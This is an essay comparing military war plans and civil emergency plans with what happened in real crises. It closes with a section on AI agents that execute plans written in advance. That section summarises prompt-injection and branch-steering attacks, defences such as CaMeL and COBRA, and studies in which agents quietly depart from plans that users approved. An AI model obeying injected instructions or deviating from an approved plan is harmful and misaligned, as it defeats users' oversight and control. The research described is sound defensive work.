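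Another reason was that nobody could count on communications working during a war. In August 1959 General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had asked for operations "pre-planned for automatic execution" that would depend as little as possible on communication after the war began. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, has published his memorandum along with his colleagues' objections. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the navy, thought a single plan would be less flexible than leaving strikes to several regional commanders. He also suspected the air force of trying to take over all nuclear weapons. Vice-Admiral Fitzhugh Lee wanted to be able to stop the attack or hold back parts of it.

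David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, raised the most famous objection. He asked General Thomas Power, who directed the planning, whether the United States could leave China out if China was not fighting. Power reportedly said he hoped nobody would think of that, "because it would really screw up the plan". The exchange comes from interviews that the journalist Fred Kaplan conducted years later, so the wording may not be exact. But Shoup made the same complaint in a February 1961 document that survives.

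The secretary of defence and the chiefs, who approved the plan, had little time to examine it, as they could review the finished version only in late November and early December 1960. President Eisenhower, who had insisted on a fully integrated first strike, confided to an aide that the plan frightened the devil out of him, but he was about to leave office.

Kennedy's staff asked basic questions about the plan only after it was in force. On 19 September 1961 his military adviser, General Maxwell Taylor, passed on a list for Power to answer the next day (*Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to Gen. Lemnitzer, September 19*). It included whether whole areas could be left out, whether the president could stop the attack if the enemy surrendered, and what would happen if the bombers took off on a false alarm and had to return. These questions concern triggers, stopping points and branches, and an approver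 would normally want them answered before signing. Earlier that month *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), a White House memorandum by the adviser Carl Kaysen, had pointed out that the plan predated the current crisis over Berlin and rested on ideas that might not suit it.

### More options

General Lyman Lemnitzer, Twining's successor, thought the critics underrated the existing options. He wrote in *Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to McNamara, June 15* that there was more variety than the numbered options suggested, and promised that the next plan would spell out the others in orders prepared in advance. He was right that the forces could do more than the numbered options showed, but in a crisis, a president with perhaps 15 minutes' warning would have had little use for an option that nobody had turned into an order.

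The next plan, SIOP-63, took effect in August 1962. According to Burr, it took eight months to prepare, compared with a few for SIOP-62. It had five main options, which combined the tasks of destroying nuclear forces, other military forces, and cities. Permitted variations expanded these to as many as 4,000 courses of action, by the planners' count. Yet one insider called the main options "five choices for massive retaliation" because each was so large.

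The planning staff doubted that the new flexibility would work. Defence secretary Robert McNamara hoped that if the United States spared Soviet cities at first, the Soviet Union would spare American ones. The staff replied that nobody could know whether Soviet leaders would accept this reasoning. They also expected a nuclear attack to damage the communications that a president would need to choose among options. Better drafting of the plans would not have met either objection.

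Presidents kept asking for smaller nuclear options. The History News Network reports that Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, feared "being paralyzed in a crisis" because every plan was for all-out war. Nixon ordered new plans in January 1974. Kissinger found many of the drafts he saw that year too timid. He thought too mild a strike might persuade the enemy to carry on, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Too Mild a Nuclear Option?* The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Limited Nuclear War* reports that many officials doubted limited strikes were any more plausible than massive ones. Presidents Carter and Reagan issued further directives on targeting, which are included in the National Security Archive's *US Nuclear Weapons Posture During Cold War* (2020). By Burr's account, limited options became available only in the late 1970s and early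 1980s, about twenty years after Shoup's question. They have never been used, so it is unknown whether they would have kept a war small.

### Patton's three lines of attack

In December 1944 General George Patton's American Third Army used branches that its staff had sketched only days earlier. The army was preparing to attack east into Germany. On 9 December, a week before the Germans struck in the Ardennes to the north, Patton's intelligence chief, Oscar Koch, briefed him on a possible German attack there. According to the U.S. Army's *Third Army G2 Predicts Battle of the Bulge, 9 December 1944*, Koch reviewed the terrain and the forces on both sides and told Patton that the Germans would have the advantage. Koch later recalled that Patton had his staff start outline plans in case the attack came.

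After the German attack, General Omar Bradley ordered three of Patton's divisions north. Before Patton left to meet General Eisenhower at Verdun on 19 December, he and his staff worked out three possible lines of attack and gave each a code word, as he wrote in *War As I Knew It* (1947). He then telephoned the choice from Verdun. The U.S. Army's official history gives 22 December as the date set for Patton's attack. It began on time, and his tanks reached the besieged town of Bastogne four days later.

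The order of events is the best evidence that the preparation mattered. Part of the 4th Armored Division was on the road soon after midnight on 19 December, hours before the Verdun meeting started. If the staff had begun planning only after the meeting, the attack would almost certainly have come later, and a delay would have mattered because the defenders of Bastogne were short of ammunition.

But the gain may have been only a day or two. Without any such plan, the 7th Armored Division drove south to the threatened town of St Vith within about a day of receiving its orders. Zabecki (2024), in *Patton at Bastogne*, also warns against the version in the film *Patton*, in which the general thinks of the turn himself and amazes the room by promising an attack in 48 hours. Zabecki considers the scene bad history and an even worse picture of how armies move. Patton's branches were rough outlines,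 which was enough because trucks and tanks on roads can change direction far more easily than 11,000 trains.

### Three causes of rigidity

People often call all these plans rigid, but the causes differ, and so do the remedies.

Some plans are rigid because a step can't be undone. Austria-Hungary is a clearer example than Germany. At the end of July 1914, its Second Army was travelling south to fight Serbia when it became clear that Russia would fight too. The railway staff told the chief of the general staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, that the army could not turn round on the way without causing chaos. It finished its journey, then boarded trains again for the Russian front and arrived late. A simpler example is a missile that can't be recalled after launch. Planners can reduce this rigidity by putting a decision point before the irreversible step, when the necessary information is already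 available, or by taking the step later.

Other plans are rigid because nobody wrote the branch or somebody stopped maintaining it. The German staff had an eastern plan and let it lapse. The Austrians had not settled what to do if Russia joined after a war with Serbia had begun, although Weapons and Warfare describes this as much likelier than a war with both from the start. About twenty divisions would already be in the south, leaving fewer than thirty for the offensive Conrad had promised Moltke. Writing the branch would have taken months of staff work and might have shown that Conrad could not keep his promise, which was perhaps a reason for not writing it.

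Sometimes a branch exists but the commanders don't want to use it. The chiefs told Kennedy that he could spare the cities, and in the same briefing advised against it. Adding more branches doesn't solve this problem. An approver has to find out beforehand whether the executor would carry out each branch, for instance by ordering it in an exercise and watching what happens.

One case can have several of these causes. Moltke lacked an eastern timetable and also thought it dangerous to turn his back on France. He gave Wilhelm both reasons, so his answer doesn't show whether either would have been enough on its own.

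### How much such cases can prove

Historians study July 1914 because it ended in catastrophe. Few people outside the field have heard of the winter of 1912–13, when Austria-Hungary and Russia both strengthened their forces along their common border during the Balkan Wars and then stood them down. A reader who knows only 1914 will overestimate how often military preparations run out of control. Similarly, anyone who learns about branches from Patton will expect them to work more often than they do.

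Moltke, Staab and Patton also had reputations to protect, since each was describing his own conduct, two of them after a defeat. The SIOP papers are better evidence because officials wrote them at the time and for each other. They show why the planners resisted branches, but they can't show whether branches would have worked, because nobody carried out the plan.

A single case can still refute a general claim. Joffre's order of 2 August shows that a railway timetable can have room for alternatives, and SIOP-63 shows that adding options is not enough to make a plan flexible. But to estimate how often branches help, a historian would have to choose plans without regard to their outcomes and include plans for wars that never happened.

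## Emergency plans compared with what happened in disasters

Oil companies, cities and health ministries have had to use their emergency plans, whereas nobody has had to carry out a nuclear war plan. Official inquiries afterwards compared the emergency plans with what happened, and several found that regulators or ministers had accepted plans that could not have worked.

### Plans that reassure

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke argued that organisations running dangerous operations have to show that they could control a catastrophe even when nobody knows how. They therefore write what he called "fantasy documents", plans that serve mainly to persuade regulators, courts and neighbours that the danger is manageable. Clarke recalled in *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf* (2010) that the idea came to him in Alaska, where he found that the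 oil port of Valdez had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill.

One of his cases is the US Postal Service's plan for delivering mail after a nuclear war, which covered lines of command, transport and replacements for officials who had died. According to *Mauro F. Guillén's review* (2001), members of Congress asked who would be left to write letters or pay bills. Another case is the planned evacuation of Long Island in the event of a nuclear power plant accident. Electricity companies often deal with storms, so they based their nuclear plans on methods that had worked in them. But moving hundreds of thousands of people off a crowded island is a different task, and some emergency workers might leave their posts to look after their families.

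Clarke sees this kind of borrowed experience as a typical sign of a fantasy document. An engineer would make the same mistake by timing the database rollback with a thousand test customers and promising the same time for ten million. It is also a bad sign if the planners assume nearly everything will go well, if nobody has tested the plan realistically, or if nobody has ever achieved the promised result.

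Clarke thinks companies and governments may well believe in their own plans, and he doesn't accuse all planners of lying. Guillén notes that Clarke's book also describes disasters that realistic planning made less severe. Guillén mainly criticizes Clarke for wavering on whether fantasy documents have no effect or make people less careful.

### Two oil spills

Shortly after midnight on 24 March 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez struck a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska. It spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil (about 260,000 barrels), most of it within five hours. The main response plan belonged to Alyeska, the company that ran the Alaska pipeline and its terminal for seven oil companies.

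Alyeska had described a spill of almost this size. Clarke (1989), in *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill*, examined its scenario for 200,000 barrels, which it had included only because state regulators insisted. The planners assumed a wind of 5 knots, good visibility, perfect communications and smooth cooperation between agencies. They expected crews to recover half the oil at sea. The detail took up two pages of a 248-page plan. (Clarke's 2010 essay also quotes a forecast that only 2.5 per cent of the oil would escape, but that figure belongs to Alyeska's scenario for 4,000 barrels.)

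GAO's *Adequacy of Preparation and Response to Exxon Valdez Oil Spill* (1989), an audit for the US Congress, found that Alyeska had assembled people and equipment for a "most likely" spill of 42,000 to 84,000 gallons, less than 1 per cent of what the ship lost. The company had 4,000 gallons of dispersant, a chemical that breaks up oil, but needed nearly 500,000, by Clarke's account. Its response barge was under repair, and the floating barriers were not on board. The NTSB calculated that a loaded barge could have arrived within the promised five hours. Loading, preparing and towing this one took almost ten hours longer.

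Clarke rejected the common conclusion that a good strategy had been poorly executed, and the recovery figures mostly support him. Coast Guard officials told GAO that crews can typically recover 10 to 15 per cent of a major spill at best. GAO's expert thought that 35 to 45 per cent would have been possible in ideal conditions with all the extra equipment that had reached the sound by August 1989. On the third day, winds of 70 miles an hour stopped the work. If the barge had arrived on time, it might have saved some beaches, but Alyeska still couldn't have kept its promise.

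Alyeska's president, George Nelson, similarly said in a private conversation, recorded and quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Alyeska Tapes Shed New Light on Valdez Spill*, that the late equipment "frankly didn't do a damn bit of good". This view was also convenient for a company facing criticism for being late.

Exxon took over the response on 25 March under its own plan, which contained nothing specific to Prince William Sound. In *The Exxon Valdez Oil Spill*, their report to the president, Skinner and Reilly (1989) found that the various plans did not refer to each other or settle who was in command. They wrote that the plans had "an unreal quality" and arguably made people more complacent.

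Twenty-one years later BP had a plan with a much larger worst case. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and the well leaked into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days, initially at about 60,000 barrels a day. BP's almost 600-page regional plan allowed for a leak of up to 250,000 barrels a day and listed equipment that could supposedly recover nearly 500,000 a day. The government later estimated that skimming ships had collected about 3 per cent of the oil, or roughly 150,000 barrels, during the whole response, which was less than a third of the capacity BP had claimed for a single day.

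BP's plan listed walruses, seals and sea otters as sensitive wildlife, though none of them live in the Gulf. It also named a turtle expert who had died four years before BP submitted it. It emerged at a congressional hearing that three other oil companies had also listed walruses in their Gulf plans. Listing walruses did no direct harm, but it shows that neither the companies nor the federal agency that approved the plans had read them carefully. More seriously, BP had no tested way to close a leaking well a mile under water, and engineers had to develop one while the oil flowed.

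In both spills, the approved scenario was about as large as the actual spill or larger. The plans fell short on resources and relied on a technology that could not do what the planners claimed. An approver who checked only whether a plan included the worst case would have approved both.

### Fukushima and the pandemic

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan from the electricity grid, and a tsunami about 14 metres high then flooded most of its emergency generators, switchgear and batteries. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had protected the plant against waves of about 6 metres. Its manuals for severe accidents described how to cool the reactors and release pressure, assuming that operators would have working instruments and some power, borrowed from a neighbouring reactor if necessary. The tsunami knocked out power at the neighbouring reactors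 too, much as a single engine failure had disabled all three hydraulic systems on United 232.

Three reactors melted down in the accident. Operators in the control room for units 1 and 2 worked by torchlight and connected car batteries to read a few instruments. Managers believed for hours that the emergency cooling of unit 1 was running, although its valves had closed. To release pressure from unit 1, workers had to open valves by hand in high radiation, which took almost a day.

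The planning scenario for Fukushima Daiichi left out a long loss of all alternating-current power. Japan's regulators had decided in 1990 that designers need not consider one, because they expected the power lines or generators to be repaired soon. Fukushima Daini, a plant 12 kilometres to the south run by the same company, shows how much depended on this assumption. It kept one power line and most of its instrument readings. About 200 workers laid some 9 kilometres of cable by hand, and they cooled all four reactors safely. The flood at Daini was also less severe, so the comparison is imperfect.

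In the United Kingdom, the planning scenario was large enough but of the wrong kind. The government's only pandemic strategy, dating from 2011, was for influenza and asked local planners to prepare for as many as 315,000 extra deaths. It assumed that nobody could stop a new influenza virus from spreading, so it concentrated on treating the sick and keeping services running. After Covid-19 arrived, ministers ordered a national lockdown on 23 March 2020, for which the strategy had no branch.

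The chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) concluded that the government neither applied nor adapted the strategy, and had never properly tested it. City AM's *Covid-19 Inquiry* reports that officials had held no exercises for mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory distancing or lockdowns. The Inquiry also complained of "reams of documentation" that were outdated and full of jargon (quoted in The National, 2024).

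In its second report, in November 2025, the Inquiry judged the response "too little, too late". It cited modelling in which locking down a week earlier led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England during the first wave. A branch with a clear trigger might have prevented that delay. But ministers would still have had to accept a drastic measure on uncertain evidence, and some might have resisted it even if it was in the plan.

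Clarke's term fits the British strategy less well than it fits the oil plans. Officials planned for the influenza they expected, and it's unclear how well their strategy would have worked against it.

### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

In July 2004, about a year before Hurricane Katrina, more than 250 officials met in Baton Rouge to plan for a similar storm. In the exercise, an imaginary hurricane named Pam put 10 to 20 feet of water in New Orleans and forced a million people to leave. The officials drafted plans for rescue, shelter and supplies, but a shortage of money delayed the follow-up workshops, and the plans were unfinished when Katrina struck on 29 August 2005. Floodwalls broke, about 80 per cent of the city flooded and well over a thousand people died.

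The levees broke, whereas in the Pam scenario water only flowed over them, but this made little difference to what people needed. Failures to carry out the plans mattered more. Around 100,000 residents had no car, and the state's plan of April 2005 made its transport department responsible for arranging their evacuation. The department's head later admitted to Senate investigators that it had done nothing to arrange it. Buses for the people stranded in the Superdome, a sports stadium, did not arrive in large numbers until three days after the storm.

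Other parts of the preparation worked. In September 2004, people fleeing Hurricane Ivan sat in traffic jams for hours. The state then rewrote its plan for using both sides of the motorways for outbound traffic, and more than a million people drove out before Katrina. Rescue crews also used an idea from Pam and took people by boat to patches of high ground, to be collected later. So a single emergency plan can contain a branch that has been tried and corrected as well as one that has never been tried.

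### Working relations and evidence of benefit

Some disaster researchers think a plan's contents matter less than who wrote it together. New York City's emergency operations centre was in a building that collapsed on 11 September 2001. *Elements of Resilience After the World Trade Center Disaster* (Kendra and Wachtendorf, 2003) describes how the staff set up a new one within days. They had lost their equipment, but they still knew each other's jobs. The pier they moved to was available because the city had booked it for an exercise on 12 September.

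According to *Foundation Stones for Disaster Readiness*, New York's police and fire departments did not regularly exercise together before the September 11 attacks, and their radios were incompatible. So when police helicopter crews saw that the second tower was about to fall, the warning did not reach many of the firefighters inside.

Peter Denning of the US Naval Postgraduate School found that the quality of disaster relief was unrelated to planning or equipment and depended on the network of people that formed, according to a summary of his research in SoL (2018), the journal of a society for organisational learning. After the Exxon Valdez spill, for example, no major organisation put barriers around the salmon hatchery at Sawmill Bay for several days, although Alyeska had promised to do so within six hours even in its small-spill scenario. Local fishing crews pooled their money, bought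 barriers from as far away as Japan and saved the bay. But they still needed the equipment, and they might have needed less luck if somebody had stored it nearby.

Rescue services in Sioux City, Iowa, are the usual example of emergency planning that worked. Al Haynes, the captain of United 232, later said that in 1987 the rescuers had rehearsed the crash of a wide-body airliner on a closed runway with 150 survivors, though no aircraft that size served the airport. The organisers then decided they would need help from more of the surrounding towns. In July 1989 his DC-10 crashed on the same runway and 184 people survived. Haynes gave the rescuers much of the credit. They also had more than half an hour's warning, daylight, two hospitals in the middle of a shift change and a National Guard unit on duty at the airport, so the crash doesn't show how many lives the rehearsal saved.

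Larger studies would be more convincing, but few measure what happens in a real emergency. *What Is the Value of Health Emergency Preparedness Exercises?* (Skryabina et al., 2017) reviewed several dozen studies. Participants usually gained knowledge and confidence, but hardly any of the studies followed them into a later disaster. *Plan Quality and Mitigating Damage from Natural Disasters* (Nelson and French, 2002) found that the 1994 Northridge earthquake in California did less damage where local governments had better earthquake safety plans. Those plans dealt mostly with where and how people could build, so the finding supports prevention more than prepared responses. Places with good plans may also have had more careful builders or newer houses.

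The United States ranked first and the United Kingdom second in the 2019 Global Health Security Index, which scores countries' preparedness, but both did badly in the COVID-19 pandemic a year later. *Pandemic Preparedness and COVID-19*, a 2022 study of 177 countries in the *Lancet*, found no meaningful link between such scores and infection or fatality rates. Trust in government and in other people predicted infections better. But Ledesma and colleagues (2023) found that countries with higher scores had lower death rates after adjusting for older populations and unrecorded deaths, though the United States remained an exception. The result depends on the adjustments used, which suggests that the scores capture at most part of what helps.

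Eriksson and McConnell (2011) argue in *Contingency planning for crisis management* that a crisis response can go well despite poor planning or badly despite good planning, because planners can anticipate only some of the influences on a crisis. It is therefore unfair to judge planners by the outcome alone.

### What an approver could have known

After an accident, someone can nearly always find a warning that people ignored. Marcus and Nichols (1999), in *On the Edge*, observe that victims' lawyers always find one, and Choo (2008), in *Organizational Disasters*, asks why signals that are clear in hindsight are so hard to act on beforehand. Clarke picked plans that looked foolish, and most of them looked more foolish after the event than before it. A fair test of his thesis can therefore use only what an approver could have found out before signing the plan.

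By that standard, many of the faults in these plans were discoverable. None of the following checks requires predicting a particular disaster.

| Check | What it could have shown |
|---|---|
| Compare the promised result with past results | Alyeska promised to recover half the oil; 10 to 15 per cent was typical at best |
| Compare the supplies with the task | Alyeska had less than 1 per cent of the dispersant it needed |
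| Make one assumption less favourable | In a storm, neither ships nor aircraft could have worked in Prince William Sound |
| Inspect the equipment and call the people named | BP's turtle expert was dead |
| Take away something that every branch relies on | Without power, Fukushima's operators could not follow their manuals |
| Ask when somebody last practised the hardest step | British officials had never practised mass contact tracing |
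| Ask each organisation what it has done about its task | Louisiana's transport department had not arranged any evacuation transport |

Most of these checks take a few hours and some arithmetic. Fukushima is the exception, where an approver would first have had to think of checking the plan on the assumption that the power had failed. But TEPCO had a hint, because its engineers had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site.

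Sioux City's plan would have done well on the same checks, because its organisers had rehearsed an event larger than they expected and changed the plan afterwards. The motorway plan for New Orleans would also have passed. But nobody has applied the checks to a random sample of plans before any disaster, so we don't know how many useful plans they would reject. GAO found that in many states the industry planned for oil spills only voluntarily, and suspected that the rest of the country was as unprepared as Alaska. A strict approver might have rejected almost every oil spill plan in the United States, and would probably have been right to, given the recovery figures.

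These checks show whether a plan can do what its writers claim, the part of Clarke's thesis an approver most needs. They can't show that the writers meant to reassure the public rather than guide a response. The approver doesn't have to settle that, since a plan with 4,000 gallons of dispersant works no better if its writers were sincere.

A long quiet period is poor evidence that a plan is good enough. Before 1989 about 8,700 tankers had crossed Prince William Sound in 12 years without a major spill, and according to GAO this made the existing precautions seem acceptable. By the 3/*n* rule, that record was still compatible with a major spill every four years. It was also no evidence that the response would work, because nobody had tried it in realistic conditions. Alyeska had disbanded its dedicated response team in 1981. People may have relaxed because of the plan or because of the safe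 years. The evidence doesn't show which, so Guillén's question remains open.

Some reviewers recognised the plan's weakness in advance. In May 1977, Randy Bayliss, a state official, reported that the federal pipeline office and the Coast Guard thought the plans for Valdez and the sound were quite good, while three other reviewing bodies said they "stink". The authorities approved the plans in June, about a month before oil was due to flow, on the understanding that Alyeska would keep improving them. That December, Bayliss checked the equipment listed in the terminal plan and found that 137 of the 170 items were broken or missing.

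The approvers lacked power more than information, so they could complain about a symbolic plan but couldn't refuse it. The state's pipeline office doubted that it had jurisdiction over the plan for the sound, and a federal court soon took away much of the state's authority over tankers. The Coast Guard believed it could not require a shipper to have a plan, choose the size of spill the plan covered or insist on a test.

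After the Exxon Valdez spill, Alaska gained the power to refuse large tankers that lack a plan, and the equipment to carry it out, for containing and cleaning up 300,000 barrels within 72 hours. *How Alaskans reimagined oil spill prevention and response*, from PWSRCAC, the citizens' council for Prince William Sound, describes the system that grew out of the first emergency measures, which includes escort tugs, storage barges, skimmers and trained crews. The tugs may be the most valuable part, because they can keep a ship from hitting the rocks.

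In January 1999 state regulators tested the new plan with a surprise drill in Valdez. According to Petroleum News' *DEC finds deficiencies with Alyeska spill response* (1999), almost none of Alyeska's response workers had completed the training for their jobs, and some didn't know what they were supposed to do in a spill.

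## Experiments with AI agents that execute plans written in advance

When Alaska's regulators tested the new oil spill plan, some workers didn't know their part in it. Software that runs a plan line by line can't fail this way, and since 2025 researchers have built AI agents around such software. Their experiments show how many branches a plan for an ordinary computer task needs, and how much worse an agent performs when it plans before seeing anything.

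### Planning before reading

In most AI agents, a language model picks an action, sees the result and then picks the next one. This makes the agent adaptable, but any web page or email it reads can also influence what it does next. If an outsider has planted instructions there, the agent may obey them, a problem called *prompt injection*.

In a plan-then-execute agent, one component writes the whole plan and another carries it out, a division of roles much like the open agency model's. In *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) add an optional verifier, a person or program that inspects the plan before execution. The planner finishes before the agent reads any outside data, so nothing in the data can add a step. A fixed plan becomes a weakness if it is wrong and the agent cannot replan.

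CaMeL, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, uses a program as the plan. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. The planner, a language model, receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from a text, the interpreter passes the text to a second language model. This reader has no tools and can only return a value, such as a name or a yes or no.
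4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against security policies.

For step 10 of the database move, a simplified plan with two branches might look like this:

```python
messages = read_messages("support", hours=24)
missing = ask_reader("Does a customer report a missing record?", messages)
delay = measure_delay("new_server")

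if missing:
    send_report("engineers", messages)
elif delay > 2:
    send_report("engineers", delay)
else:
    archive("old_server")
```

Whatever the customers' messages contain, the agent can only send a report to the engineers or archive the old server. It can't delete a table or write to anyone else, because the program contains no such action. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) state the guarantee in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* as follows: outside data can select among the plan's existing branches but can't add new ones.

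The guarantee doesn't cover whether the reader's answer is right. If the reader overlooks a complaint, the agent archives the only server that still has the missing record. CaMeL's policies help with other mistakes, such as sending messages to someone who isn't allowed to read them.

CaMeL also can't handle a task whose steps are in the outside data, such as "follow the instructions in the supplier's guide". And the guarantee can fail when agents call other agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The first two treated a text from a database as data, but the third received it as part of its instructions and changed its plan accordingly. Passing instructions and data through separate channels solved this. In a larger test, attacks succeeded in 12.9 per cent of cases without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with each agent protected individually, and none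 with separate channels. Separating the channels made the system somewhat less useful, though the loss was smaller with stronger models.

### Plans for using a computer

A typed tool is a function with fixed kinds of input and output, such as one that sends an email to a given address. A planner can often list everything such a tool might return. An agent that uses a screen and mouse can encounter far more situations. The browser may be closed, a cookie notice may cover the page, or a button may have an unexpected name.

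Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a planner could write contingency branches without ever seeing the screen. In their plans, a second model first describes the screen. The plan then has that description compared with a predicted condition, such as "a cookie notice is visible", and acts on the result.

| Average per plan | Typed tools | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 52 | 213 |
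| Tool calls | 4.9 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 39.7 |
| Branches that depend on a model's reading of outside data | 1.9 | 24.2 |

About half of the tool calls in a computer-use plan were fallbacks that the agent didn't need in a given run, but they still seem to have been worth writing. With a generic prompt, the planner wrote only 11.3 branches per plan, and the agent solved 11 of 60 tasks in up to three tries. With the new method, which produced more branches, it solved 35. The new method's prompt also contained advice on using websites and applications, so the extra branches may not explain the whole gain.

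Foerster and colleagues report that the design keeps up to 57 per cent of the performance of frontier models, but this figure depends on how they tested it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, choosing one action at a time, solved 109 of 339 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. The researchers gave only those 109 tasks to the new design, which solved 62 of them in at least one of five tries. In a single try, it solved 31, or 28 per cent. The researchers had also limited Claude to 15 steps per task to save time and money. Claude scored 38 per cent here, compared with its published score of 58 per cent on the full benchmark with 50 steps.

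The results were better for UI-TARS, a small open model, when a stronger model wrote the plans. UI-TARS solved 60 of the 339 tasks alone. With the plans, it solved 51 in one try and 77 in up to three. The reported 19 per cent improvement for small models compares up to three tries with plans to one try without them.

The later paper *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison, with the same model in every role and five tries for each method. It tests an improved version of the design on 361 tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 184 tasks when it chose one action at a time and 140 when it planned in advance, without seeing the screen. Kimi K2.5 completed 152 and 92, respectively. Planning in advance therefore reduced the number of completed tasks by about 24 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 39 per cent for Kimi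 K2.5.

### When a false observation selects an approved branch

If a plan's branches depend on a model's description of the screen, a false description can send the agent down the wrong branch. Someone who controls part of a web page may be able to cause such an error and make the agent do something harmful without leaving its approved plan.

COBRA, a system by Zingrillo and colleagues, limits what each branch may do. Before the run, the planner gives every branch a list of permitted websites, tools and values. Separate software then checks the agent's outgoing requests against the list for the current branch. It checks requests rather than clicks because the same click could open a preview or submit a payment. The permissions expire when the agent leaves the branch.

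On the researchers' own benchmark, none of 199 attacks on COBRA caused the intended harm. Of the 74 attacks that also applied to other designs, 88 per cent succeeded against Foerster and colleagues' design and 91 per cent against an agent that chose one action at a time. COBRA kept 97 per cent of the usefulness of Foerster and colleagues' design, which had already lost some by planning in advance.

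By the 3/*n* rule, no failures in 199 trials puts the failure rate below about 1.5 per cent, but only for attacks like those in the benchmark. Real attackers look for cases that the designers missed. COBRA also needs a description of what each website allows users to do. On another benchmark, all 14 attacks that misused a permitted site succeeded when COBRA had only a list of permitted sites, and none succeeded once it had the descriptions. The planner also writes the limits, which were right in 28 of 30 cases that the researchers checked, too strict in one and too loose in the other.

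COBRA doesn't check whether the agent has chosen the right branch. In the database example, the last branch is meant to archive the old server, so limits on that branch wouldn't stop the agent from archiving it by mistake. If permission to act depends on something the agent can learn only from an untrusted source, COBRA's planner is supposed to ask the user before the run, but the user can't know then whether a customer will report a missing record the next day.

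### Checking every path before the run

Because a CaMeL plan is a program, other software can examine all its paths before the agent acts. Nikolaou and colleagues' system translates the plan into a diagram of states and transitions, then runs a *model checker*, a program that searches such diagrams for rule violations. The rules use temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic.

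For the database move, a useful rule would be

**A**[¬*close* **U** *compared*]

Here **A** means "on every path", ¬ means "not" and **U** means "until", so on every path the agent must not close the old database until it has compared the two copies. If the plan contained the branch that skips the comparison when it takes too long, the model checker would find that path and return it as a counterexample. The system then translates the counterexample into plain language and prompts the planner to repair the plan.

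The check can reject a safe plan because it treats every loop as if it could stop or continue after any round. It also can't verify that a comparison will give the right answer. Somebody has to think of the rules first, and although a language model can help translate them from plain language into logic, the approver then has to trust or check the translation.

### Do agents follow plans that nothing enforces?

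Many agents write a plan but still choose one action at a time, with the plan included in their instructions. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) measured how often three open models kept to such plans. The study's software counted a plan as followed if the agent carried out every checkable step in order, even if it took other actions in between. The benchmarks covered simulated household tasks (ALFWorld), websites (Mind2Web and WebArena) and software repairs (SWE-bench). The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent followed its plan, overall and by number of planned steps.

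| Benchmark | Model | Overall | Under 4 | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 | Over 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 27.4 | 53 | 37 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.6 | 23.7 | 67 | 37 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| ALFWorld | Gemma 4 | 21.5 | 92 | 50 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4 | 44.6 | 73 | 39 | 31 | 10 | 6 |
| Mind2Web | Qwen3.6 | 36.1 | 62 | 32 | 18 | 9 | 4 |
| Mind2Web | Gemma 4 | 28.2 | 70 | 25 | 13 | 13 | 11 |
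| SWE-bench | DeepSeek-V4 | 25.4 | 33 | 26 | 16 | 21 | 0 |
| SWE-bench | Qwen3.6 | 23.5 | 48 | 22 | 14 | 6 | 4 |
| SWE-bench | Gemma 4 | 12.1 | 33 | 13 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4 | 67.9 | 85 | 69 | 64 | 45 | 25 |
| WebArena | Qwen3.6 | 42.2 | 66 | 59 | 40 | 18 | 5 |
| WebArena | Gemma 4 | 61.4 | 76 | 66 | 54 | 52 | 33 |

The abstract gives a range of 22 to 45 per cent for three of the benchmarks, but Gemma's 12 per cent on SWE-bench is well below it. The range excludes WebArena, where two models followed more than 60 per cent of their plans. The WebArena figures are less certain because they differ between the paper's text and its table.

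In every row, the agents followed the shortest plans most often. This is partly because longer plans have more steps to miss, and missing one fails the whole plan. The software also agreed only weakly with two human annotators when judging 100 runs. But the annotators agreed with each other hardly any better, which suggests that it's often unclear whether an agent has followed a plan.

With an executor that followed one fixed plan, the setup closest to carrying out a plan approved in advance, DeepSeek's success rate rose only from 48 to 56 per cent in ALFWorld and from 36 to 37 per cent on SWE-bench. Its larger gains came from other executors. One that ran several candidate plans and kept the best result reached 92 per cent in ALFWorld, and one that divided the task into subtasks reached 44 per cent on SWE-bench. Gemma gained much more from a fixed plan in ALFWorld, rising from 15 to 52 per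 cent, so weaker models may benefit more from having to keep to a plan.

Users notice when agents depart from plans. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 descriptions of an agent handling a task badly. In 763 of them (11.5 per cent), the agent had departed from the expected course, often a plan it had shared with the user. One user complained, in the researchers' paraphrase, "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else." In 117 descriptions (1.8 per cent) the plan was bad, and in only 35 (0.5 per cent) the agent failed to adapt when circumstances changed.

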